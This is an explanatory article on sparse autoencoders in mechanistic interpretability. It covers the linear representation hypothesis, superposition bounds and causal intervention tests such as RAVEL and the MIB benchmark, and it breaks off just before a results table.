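# Why sparse autoencoders struggle in causal tests of language model features, and the linear representation hypothesis behind them

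## What are features, sparse autoencoders and causal tests?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one property that the language model represents, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a program. If so, a person could see what the model is representing and change it. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a network as well as its inputs and outputs.

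### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process these tokens through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, at one layer and one token position. In Pythia-70M, a small open model often used in early work on sparse autoencoders, the main activation vector has 512 entries.

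That main vector is the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions, where h stands for the vectors at all positions:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step, Attn, brings in information from other positions, so the vector for "bank" can include information from an earlier "river". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The entries of the longer vector are the model's neurons. Since layers only add to the stream, what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. This makes the stream a convenient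 place to both inspect and intervene.

Some neurons in a language model seem to stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. We can infer little about the input from this neuron's activity, and changing it would presumably disturb the model's handling of all four kinds of text. Single coordinates of the residual stream look even less promising as units of meaning, because no operation in the model singles them out. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. If that is right, the units to look for are directions that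 span many neurons, although the case against reading neurons directly is less settled than it once seemed.

A feature is a property of the input or output that the model itself represents and may use. An entry in an SAE's dictionary is usually called a latent. Early papers used "feature" for both, but *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them. The distinction matters because we can't assume that any given latent matches a feature of the model.

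### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a longer vector z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent and gives its activation strength; a latent fires when its strength is above zero. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent, written d_i. Spelled out, the second equation is

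x̂ = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_M d_M

where M, the number of latents, is far larger than the number of entries in x, and nearly all the terms are zero for any one token. Whatever the sum fails to rebuild is the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations (8 billion of them in the work of Bricken and colleagues):

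loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · penalty(z)

The first term is the squared error. The second penalizes active latents, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used the sum of the activation strengths as the penalty, known as L1. Ordinary gradient-based training can't minimize the number of active latents directly, because that number does not change when a strength changes slightly. A drawback of L1 is that it also shrinks the strengths of latents that should be active. In addition, an SAE could lower the L1 penalty without becoming sparser by making all its strengths tiny and its decoder directions very long. Fixing every decoder direction at length one prevents this.

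The standard measure of sparsity is still L0, the number of active latents per token, averaged over many tokens. In *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) recommend testing new designs at L0 values between 20 and 200, the range in which earlier work found the most interpretable latents.

SAE designs differ mainly in the activation function σ. ReLU sets negative entries to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU keeps an entry only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent.

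Sparse dictionaries come from 1990s research on vision and signal processing. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2023) and Bricken and colleagues (October 2023) showed that SAEs could find readable latents in small language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. A few months later, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models, which many later experiments rely on. Its 2025 successor covers the Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026).

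SAE reconstructions are imperfect. On Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third in the reconstruction error. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing the real activations with an SAE's reconstruction consistently worsened the model's text prediction more in the residual stream than at the output of a single attention or MLP step. They conjecture that this is because everything later in the model depends on the residual stream, while any one step contributes only a small part of it.

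### How latents get their labels

Training a sparse autoencoder gives each latent a direction but no label. To label a latent, researchers collect the passages on which it activates most strongly and look for what they have in common. With thousands or millions of latents, they have to use a language model to read the passages.

Cunningham and colleagues used a language model to label latents and test the labels. The model reads some passages that activate a latent and writes a short description. It then uses the description alone to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other passages. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, a label about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object"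 scored −0.11, which means its predictions tended slightly in the wrong direction. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, the language model only has to pick out which passages in a mixed set activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy.

Labels tend to fit best where a latent activates most strongly. One latent that Bricken and colleagues studied in detail responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The latent also did not activate on several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a second Arabic latent activated instead. So even a good label describes only the typical case, and one concept may be spread over several latents.

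### From firing to causing

All of this evidence is observational, so it shows when a latent fires but not whether the firing affects the model's output. As Bricken and colleagues point out, an SAE learns from activations alone, so its latents could in principle reflect patterns in the training text that have no bearing on how the network functions. Testing this requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes an activation while the model is running, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and compares the outputs with and without the change. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, note that people mostly choose latents by observation and then use them by intervention. If observation and intervention favor different latents, the choice will be a bad one.

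*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on other mistakes such as division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. This supports the label "code error" but doesn't show how the latent affects the model's output. To test that, the researchers fixed the latent at three times its highest observed strength while the model read a correct program, and the model produced an error message for a nonexistent bug. When they set the latent to a large negative value and gave the model a program with a bug, it gave the result the program would have returned without the bug.

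One standard causal test is ablation, which removes a latent by setting its activation to zero or to an average over reference texts. Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that fires on certain apostrophes and found that this weakened the model's prediction of "s" as the next token more than that of any other token, as expected if the model uses the latent to complete words like "let's". A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may not be using the latent, or another part of the model may be performing the same function.

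Steering pushes the output towards a concept. The researcher adds a multiple of a decoder direction to the activation, or fixes the latent at a high value, which many papers call clamping. In the best-known example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Steering can test a label in contexts where the latent was inactive, using texts that played no part in writing the label. But ten times the maximum is far outside the range seen in ordinary use. The result shows that the direction can cause bridge-related text, but not that the model normally relies on it to produce such text.

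An interchange intervention avoids such extreme values by taking the replacement values from another run of the same model. Cunningham and colleagues used sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone the model has to name. They recorded the latents on a variant with Vanessa in place of Bob, copied the values of selected latents into the original run, and measured how close the predictions came to those for the variant. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, copying a few latents worked better than copying the same number of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. With the sparser dictionaries, the predictions never fully matched those for the variant, however many latents the researchers copied, because those dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately.

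### Adding back the reconstruction error

Simply changing z, decoding it and passing the result to the next layer would discard the reconstruction error, so the output could shift even if the researcher had changed no latent. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of vision models, gives this as the reason for adding only the intended change to the original activation. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe an equivalent method for language models: compute the error e = x − x̂, set the chosen latent to a new strength to get an edited vector z′, decode z′, and add e back.

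x′ = x̂(z′) + e

Putting x − x̂(z) in place of e makes the offset b_dec cancel, along with every latent that has not changed. What remains is the original activation plus, for each edited latent, the change in its strength times its decoder direction:

x′ = x + Σ (z′_i − z_i) d_i

Suppose an activation is x = (2.0, 1.1) and an SAE has two latents, with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no offset. If the encoder gives z = (2, 1), the reconstruction is (2, 1) and the error is (0, 0.1). To steer, we set the second latent to 5. The edited latents (2, 5) decode to (2, 5), and adding the error gives x′ = (2, 5.1). The shortcut gives the same result, because raising the second latent by 4 moves the activation 4 units along (0, 1). Leaving out the error would give (2, 5), which combines the intended increase of 4 with an accidental loss of 0.1. In a real SAE, the accidental change can be large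 and spread over hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The decoder directions also outnumber the dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles as these two are.

The same arithmetic applies to the other interventions. If the second latent has strength 3 in another run, copying that value into this run gives (2, 3.1). Ablating the latent gives (2, 0.1), and the remaining 0.1 lies along the direction the ablation was meant to clear. Adding the error back preserves everything the SAE failed to capture, including any missed part of the target concept. So when an ablation has little effect, the latent may be unimportant to the model, or the SAE may have captured only part of something important.

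## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim, and why expect nearly orthogonal directions?

An SAE rebuilds activations as weighted sums of directions. This is a sensible way to look for a model's features only if the model represents features as directions, which is roughly the linear representation hypothesis (LRH). The name covers several claims of very different strength, and researchers often cite evidence for one to support another.

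### Features as directions

The idea goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language models assigned to single words. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", you land close to "queen", which suggests a gender direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, turned this into a general claim about neural networks. In a linear representation, each feature i has a direction v_i, and when several features are present with strengths f_1, f_2 and so on, the activation is their weighted sum:

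x = f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + …

The hypothesis only requires activations to be a linear function of feature strengths. A feature, such as whether a text is sarcastic, can still be a complicated function of the input.

Elhage and colleagues expect networks to represent features as directions mainly because doing so is efficient. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in one step, with weights that point the same way. Extracting a feature stored nonlinearly would take extra layers. This makes linear features likely but doesn't rule out others, and Elhage and colleagues construct a nonlinear example.

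In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all or the vast majority this way. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that he should have called the strong form wrong, at least where it includes the idea that each direction has a single human-readable meaning. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the rest of the model uses that feature. That explanation must eventually end in computation that doesn't consist of further concept features.

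As Smith words it, the strong form covers the "vast majority" of features. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shorten this to "all features", which a single counterexample refutes. Several exist, such as the circles that some models use for days of the week. Smith's wording allows a few exceptions, but testing it would require counting features, and there is no agreed method for doing that. A counterexample can't refute the weak form because, as Lee and colleagues point out, its defenders can always reply that a nonlinear feature wasn't one of the "some".

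### Reading, steering and the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three things people mean by "linear". In the subspace form, differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" lie along one line. In the measurement form, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activation's entries) predicts the concept. In the intervention form, adding a vector to the activation changes the concept without changing other concepts.

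They connected these forms mathematically at the model's last step. There the model compares its final activation λ with an output vector γ(y) for each token y in the vocabulary, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Dividing two such probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

So if all the male–female differences lie along one direction g, then g is a probe for gender. Steering may need a different vector u. Adding u to λ changes the log-odds above by u·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), so u must have a positive dot product with g. It must also have a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable.

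The best vector for reading a concept can differ from the best vector for changing it without changing another. Suppose the direction for reading gender is (1, 0) and the direction for reading language is (1, 1). Steering along (1, 0) would shift language as much as gender, because its dot product with each direction is 1. Steering along (1, −1) would shift gender by 1 and leave language unchanged.

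Training doesn't determine the 45° angle between the two concepts. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A and the final activation by the inverse transpose of A leaves every probability unchanged. In the example, the matrix that keeps (1, 0) in place and moves (1, 1) to (0, 1) makes the concepts perpendicular. The steering vector then becomes (1, 0), the same as the reading direction.

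A causal inner product is a way of measuring lengths and angles under which all causally separable concepts come out perpendicular. Park and colleagues proved that, given enough such concepts, the reading and steering vectors of each concept then match. To estimate one, they assumed that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. That narrows the choice but leaves one free number per dimension. They took the simplest option, which uses the covariance matrix of the output vectors:

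⟨g, g′⟩ = gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ g′

This amounts to whitening the output vectors, meaning stretching the space until they vary equally in every direction, and then measuring ordinary angles.

They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts defined by word pairs. For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the held-out pair lined up with it. Held-out pairs lined up better than random word pairs for every concept except the one linking a thing to its part. When they added the gender vector to the final activation for "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

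### What a testable claim has to name

Whether researchers find linear structure depends a lot on what they test. In an early example given by Lee and colleagues, the GloVe word embeddings reportedly solved 75% of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" in one test, but under 30% in a larger one. They conclude that "is the LRH true?" isn't a well-defined question. A testable claim has to name the model, the layer or other location, the feature and the data.

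It also has to distinguish being readable from being used. A feature is readable at a location if some linear map W and offset b recover it from the activations x with a small enough average error over the chosen data:

average of loss(Wx + b, true value) ≤ ε

The model uses a feature if a specified change to the feature's representation produces the matching change in the output. A probe shows only that the feature can be read from an activation, because later computation may not depend on that information. Steering along the probe's direction v and checking that the probe's reading rises doesn't show use either. Adding αv to an activation x changes the reading from v·x to v·x + α‖v‖², which is an increase for any positive α and nonzero v, even if v is random.

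Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers should also specify which changes of coordinates leave the claim true. Reading and steering vectors behave differently when the coordinates change, as in the gender example. A researcher who trains a probe and then adds its weights to the activations has therefore chosen an inner product, usually without saying so. So has a researcher who trains an SAE, because the training loss measures Euclidean squared error. Normalization layers aside, one could stretch the activation space and adjust the later weights to keep the model's outputs the same, but an SAE trained on the stretched activations would minimize a different loss.

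### How superposition works

A space with d dimensions can hold at most d exactly perpendicular directions. A language model presumably represents far more than 4,096 features, so if its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, some feature directions must overlap. In superposition, the model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This can make room for many more features, because the number of directions that are all within a fixed small tolerance of perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with d.

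Two randomly chosen directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two random unit vectors in d dimensions is a sum of d products, each equally likely to be positive or negative and with variance 1/d². The sum has variance 1/d, so the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 for d = 4,096.

Now suppose we read feature i by taking the product of the activation with its unit direction v_i:

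v_i · x = f_i + Σ f_j (v_i · v_j), summed over all other features j

Interference is the sum of the contributions from the other active features. One other active feature of strength 1 contributes about 0.016, which hardly matters. If k features are active, their contributions have random signs and partly cancel, so the total grows like √k rather than k. With 100 active features, the typical error is √(100/4096) ≈ 0.16.

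An active feature reads about 1, but these errors also give inactive features nonzero readings. Suppose the model stores a million features and the errors follow a bell curve. If the next layer treats any reading above 0.5 as an active feature, it will wrongly include about 700 inactive features, compared with the 100 that are active. Raising the threshold to 0.75 cuts the false alarms to about one but misses about five of the 100. With only 10 active features, the error is 0.05, and a threshold of 0.5 produces almost no mistakes. With 1,000 active features, the error is 0.49, and no threshold works well. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once and a nonlinear step discards the small readings.

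Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. Opposite features cancel if both are present, but because the features were independent, this happened for each pair on only 4% of inputs. At 90% absence, the network stored all five as a pentagon. With unit-length directions, an active feature of strength 1 produces readings of about 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a negative offset can remove the positive ones. A version without the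 ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

It is less clear how far this carries over to language models. Superposition would produce neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but finding such neurons doesn't prove superposition. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes: perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons, features stored nonlinearly, and compositional representations that don't involve features at all.

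### How many features fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions a layer needs to hold m features, at most k of them active at once. The answer depends on how the next layer reads them. If it could use any decoding procedure, about k log(m/k) dimensions would be enough to recover every feature exactly, by an older result from the field of compressed sensing. If a linear probe has to read each feature to within a fixed error, Garg and colleagues proved these bounds, up to constant factors:

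enough: k² log m

necessary: (k² / log k) · log(m/k)

So the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which supports superposition. But doubling the number of active features now roughly quadruples the dimensions required, instead of doubling them. Adding an offset and an activation function to each probe, as an SAE's ReLU encoder does, doesn't help much.

The bounds hold for every combination of active features, including those where all the interference has the same sign. With the constants in their proof, about 5,500 dimensions are enough for a million features with five active at a time, if we accept readings that are off by up to 0.5. With 100 active, the same construction takes about 2.2 million dimensions, more than the million needed to give each feature its own dimension. The estimate of 0.16 above is much more favorable because it describes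 typical errors, where the overlaps mostly cancel. If language models do keep 100 features active in 4,096 dimensions, they probably get some bad readings.

Garg and colleagues also found that each feature's direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probes, but the directions themselves can overlap heavily. For example, if "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" adds (1, 1), the probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) read both features perfectly, although the directions are only 45° apart. Their general construction makes all the feature directions almost identical while every probe still works. This requires longer vectors, and a long probe amplifies any noise in the activation. If all directions and probes have length close to one and the error is small, each probe must nearly match its feature's direction, so different features' directions must be nearly perpendicular.

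In an SAE, a latent's encoder weights serve as the probe, and its decoder direction serves as the feature's direction. The two often differ, so people have asked which is the "true" feature vector. On this account, a feature has both a probe and a direction.

### What an SAE adds to linearity

Even if the strong form of the LRH were true, an SAE might not find the features. One reason is that a linear feature could occupy a plane or a larger subspace, which Yao and colleagues note is compatible with linearity. Each latent has only one direction, so an SAE would need several latents to cover a plane.

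The method also needs features to be sparse. You can mix the directions of any dictionary with an invertible matrix, apply the inverse matrix to the latent strengths, and get the same reconstruction. Only the sparsity penalty favors one of these solutions over the rest. If a feature is active on nearly every token, the penalty discourages giving it its own latent.

Perhaps the shakiest assumption is that a sparse and accurate reconstruction recovers the features the model uses. Smith imagines a model that represents colored shapes with three color features and three shape features. A large enough SAE could instead learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". The reconstruction would be just as good, and each shape would need one active latent rather than two. The L1 penalty would also favor these nine latents over the model's six features, because for perpendicular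 features of strength 1, the total strength falls from 2 to about 1.41.

Smith also points out that the usual way of labeling latents requires each one to make sense on its own. A model might have an internal counter, like a loop variable in a program, that is linear and one-dimensional but doesn't correspond to anything in the text. Collecting the passages that activate it wouldn't reveal what it does.

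### The evidence for linearity

The best-known test case is a small GPT model trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello. As Lee and colleagues recount, Nanda and co-workers (2023) trained linear probes to read the state of the board from the model's activations. Probes that classified stones as black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99%. Because the players alternate, "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so a direction for "mine" can't also be a direction for "black" on both moves.

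This is impressive evidence for a linear representation, but the result depends heavily on how the feature is defined. Someone who had tried only colors would have concluded that the board state was represented nonlinearly. A researcher who tries enough definitions may also eventually find one that can be read out linearly, which is a reason to fix the definition in advance or confirm the result with an intervention.

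There is also some evidence that models use linear representations. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tested an older hypothesis related to the LRH, that all of a model's information about a concept lies in one linear subspace. Erasing the subspace for verbal number (singular or plural) removed most of the information about verbal number. For at least one concept, in two language models, changing the activation within the subspace precisely controlled that concept in the generated word.

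Other properties seem to be represented linearly only some of the time. Merullo and co-workers (2025) tested whether one linear map could turn a model's vector for the subject of a relation, such as France, into its vector for the object, Paris. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, this tended to work for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training data, such as country–capital, and to fail for rarer ones, such as company–CEO. Earlier work had found the same contrast even though the models had learned both relations well, so a model can learn a relation without representing it linearly. The link with frequency is so far only a correlation, and a linear map between two vectors is a looser kind of linearity than a single direction for a feature.

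### The evidence for orthogonality

Park and colleagues found that most pairs of their 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and reported the predicted geometry for more than 900 of them.

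Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reran the follow-up's code on concepts that shouldn't have this geometry. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to sadness, though one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", also produced nearly perpendicular directions. The same pattern appeared even when they replaced the model's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

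They attribute the near-orthogonality to whitening and high dimension. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening would make all its output vectors exactly perpendicular, and any made-up hierarchy of categories would satisfy the theory. Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are still nearly perpendicular. The inner products between concept vectors would count as evidence only if they were clearly smaller than 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

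Joy and sadness may be causally separable after all, since a text can express both. That would justify the result for them, but not for the toasters and penguins. In Park and colleagues' steering experiments, adding the gender vector favored "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king". These experiments don't settle the matter, because at the last step the change in those odds is, by definition, the causal inner product of the gender direction with the difference between "King" and "king". If random concepts have products near zero, steering along one of them won't change the odds for the others either.

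The objection is much weaker against the claim that concepts have directions at all. Held-out word pairs aligned with their concept's direction better than random pairs did, and high dimension alone wouldn't produce that. Yao and colleagues treat the remaining dispute as one about which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality.

The theorems also cover only the last layer, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Most SAE experiments use earlier layers, where many nonlinear steps still separate an activation from the output. A vector perpendicular to a concept in one of those layers could still affect the concept in later ones. Probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers, which the theory doesn't cover, and Lee and colleagues call this an open problem. In one study of six behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy, the best layer was the 15th of 28.

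Directions that overlap tend to represent related concepts. In Park and colleagues' results, verb concepts overlapped with one another, and so did language pairs. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found that SAE latents that tend to fire together also cluster in space, far more than they would if their geometry were random. Near-orthogonality is therefore a reasonable default only for unrelated features, but a precise edit often has to separate related ones, such as two facts about the same city.

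## Can swapping SAE latents between inputs change one fact and leave the rest alone?

Suppose a set of latents represents the country a city is in. If we record those latents while a model reads about Tokyo and copy them into a run on Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. This is the strictest of the common causal tests, because the edit has to change one fact without changing closely related ones. SAE latents pass it only in part. In most comparisons they have done no better than the raw entries of the activation vector, and clearly worse than subspaces that researchers trained for this task.

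### How RAVEL scores a swap

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a benchmark. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The researchers keep only entities and questions that the model handles reliably without intervention.

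In each trial, researchers give the model a source text such as "Tokyo is a large city" and record the SAE latents at the last token of the city's name. They then give it a prompt about Paris, encode the activation at "Paris", replace the chosen latents with Tokyo's values, decode the result and run the remaining layers on it. If the chosen latents represent the city's country, the model should now complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

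Someone has to choose the latents, and most later studies do it by training a mask. Each latent i gets a number m_i, and its edited strength is a blend of the two runs:

z_i = (1 − s_i) · z_i(Paris) + s_i · z_i(Tokyo)

s_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−m_i / T))

Training adjusts only the numbers m_i, so that the model gives the desired answers after the swap. As the temperature T falls during training, it pushes every s_i towards 0 or 1. With m_i = 0.5, for example, s_i is 0.62 at T = 1 and 0.993 at T = 0.1. By the end, the mask copies each latent completely or not at all, and the same mask applies to every pair of cities.

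The cause score is the share of country questions on which the model's answer switches to the source city's country. For the isolation score, the researchers make the same swap, ask about each of the other attributes, and average the shares of answers that stay the same. The overall score, Disentangle, is the mean of the two.

Say we test a mask for country on ten pairs of cities. The model switches to the new country in seven cases, so the cause score is 0.7. It keeps the original language in nine cases and the original continent in five, so the isolation score is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. The overall score is the average of the two, which is also 0.7. Copying no latents would give a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, and copying all of them would ideally give the reverse. Both average 0.5, so an overall score has to be well above 0.5 to be meaningful.

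### City facts in Llama 2 and GPT-2

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Wikipedia sentences that mention the test entities. On entities held out from training, the SAEs scored 48.6%, roughly the score from changing nothing. A learned mask over the raw coordinates of the residual stream scored 52.2%. The best method, a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), scored 60.1%. DAS uses labeled interventions to find a subspace that changes the chosen attribute when swapped between inputs. This version also trained the subspace to leave the other attributes unchanged.

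The SAE edits tended either to leave the target attribute unchanged or to change other attributes too. Swapping the latents for a city's language changed the language only 5% of the time, though it preserved the other attributes 92% of the time. Swapping the latents for country changed the country 70% of the time but preserved the other attributes only 40% of the time.

This is weak evidence against the SAEs, because Huang and colleagues didn't use a learned mask to choose which latents to swap. They swapped the latents with nonzero weight in a linear probe for the attribute, and the model may not use those latents to answer the question.

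Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed this problem by training a mask for every method. They used 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small knows, and tried to change each fact without changing the other. They compared four public SAEs with DAS, which served as a ceiling, and with the raw coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons.

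With country as the target, only one of the four SAEs, a TopK SAE from OpenAI, scored about as well as the coordinates, and all four scored well below DAS. At layer 1, DAS scored 94%, the OpenAI SAE 73%, the coordinates 71%, and the other three SAEs 43%, 54% and 59%. At layer 5, DAS scored 94%, the coordinates 73%, the OpenAI SAE 70%, and the other three between 44% and 64%.

The coordinates, and the SAE that matched them, may have hardly separated country and continent. With continent as the target at layer 1, the coordinate mask preserved the country 97% of the time and produced the intended continent 48% of the time. But the 1,600 swaps per target seem to cover every pairing of the 40 cities, and if two cities share a continent, a swap that does nothing still counts as a success. The mask copied only 12% of the coordinates for continent and 89% for country, which looks a lot like copying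 almost nothing in the first case and almost everything in the second.

Some of the SAEs also lost facts before anyone swapped a latent. At layer 1, when Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the activation with one SAE's reconstruction, the model got only about half of the city facts right. The OpenAI SAE preserved 95% of them, which probably helps explain its lead. But poor reconstruction can't explain all the low scores, because at layer 5 two SAEs preserved more than 80% of the facts in the country test and still scored only 44%.

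### Choosing different latents for each sentence

A test with a fixed mask could underestimate an SAE that represents the same attribute with different latents in different contexts. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used a more lenient test that allows for this. In its task, indirect object identification, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name of the indirect object (Mary), the name of the subject (John), and which of the two comes first.

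They used these labels to build a supervised dictionary, with directions for the values of each attribute, to compare SAEs against. They first checked whether each dictionary captured what the model needs for the task. In one run they replaced activations with their reconstructions, and in another they replaced each reconstruction with the average reconstruction and left the reconstruction error in place. The supervised dictionary did well on both checks, which shows that the three attributes are a reasonable description of what the model uses.

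They then tested editing by trying to change Mary to another name, using a second sentence that differed only in that name. For each sentence separately, they searched for active latents to remove and latents from the second sentence to add, so that the activation would be close to the second sentence's. They compared the effect with that of replacing the whole activation. They also recorded how many latents each edit changed and how large the edit was, since any dictionary can succeed if the edit can replace everything.

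The SAEs had interpretable latents for the task but controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary did. This was true even of SAEs trained on sentences from the task, though they needed fewer changes than SAEs trained on general web text. Since the search could pick new latents for every sentence, the fixed mask in RAVEL can't be the only reason for poor edits. However, the search was greedy, so it may have missed better combinations of latents.

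Makelov and colleagues describe two faults in the SAEs trained on the task. In occlusion, an SAE learns latents for one attribute but misses another that the model also uses, because the second attribute has a slightly smaller effect on the activation's size. In over-splitting, an SAE spreads an attribute with only two values, such as the order of the names, over many latents with no clear meaning. Both faults also appeared in small artificial models, so they may not be specific to this task.

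### SAE latents against raw coordinates

The broadest comparison so far is the causal variable track of *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). For each task, the benchmark specifies a simple algorithm that the model might be following and tests whether part of an activation plays the role of one variable in it. For addition, the variable is the digit carried from the ones column. If part of an activation holds that digit, copying that part from a run on 30 + 47, where the carry is 0, into a run on 17 + 25, where it is 1, should change the answer from 42 to 32.

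Multiple-choice questions have two variables, the position of the correct answer and the letter the model will output. Suppose the first question has options A to D and the answer is D, and the second has options W to Z and the answer is X. Copying the position from the second question into the first should produce B, the second option, while copying the letter should produce X. Mueller and colleagues used simple multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects (MCQA) and grade-school science questions (ARC Easy). They also used RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities.

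They trained a mask over the latents of public SAEs (Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1), and did the same for principal components and raw coordinates. The table shows the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted output, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

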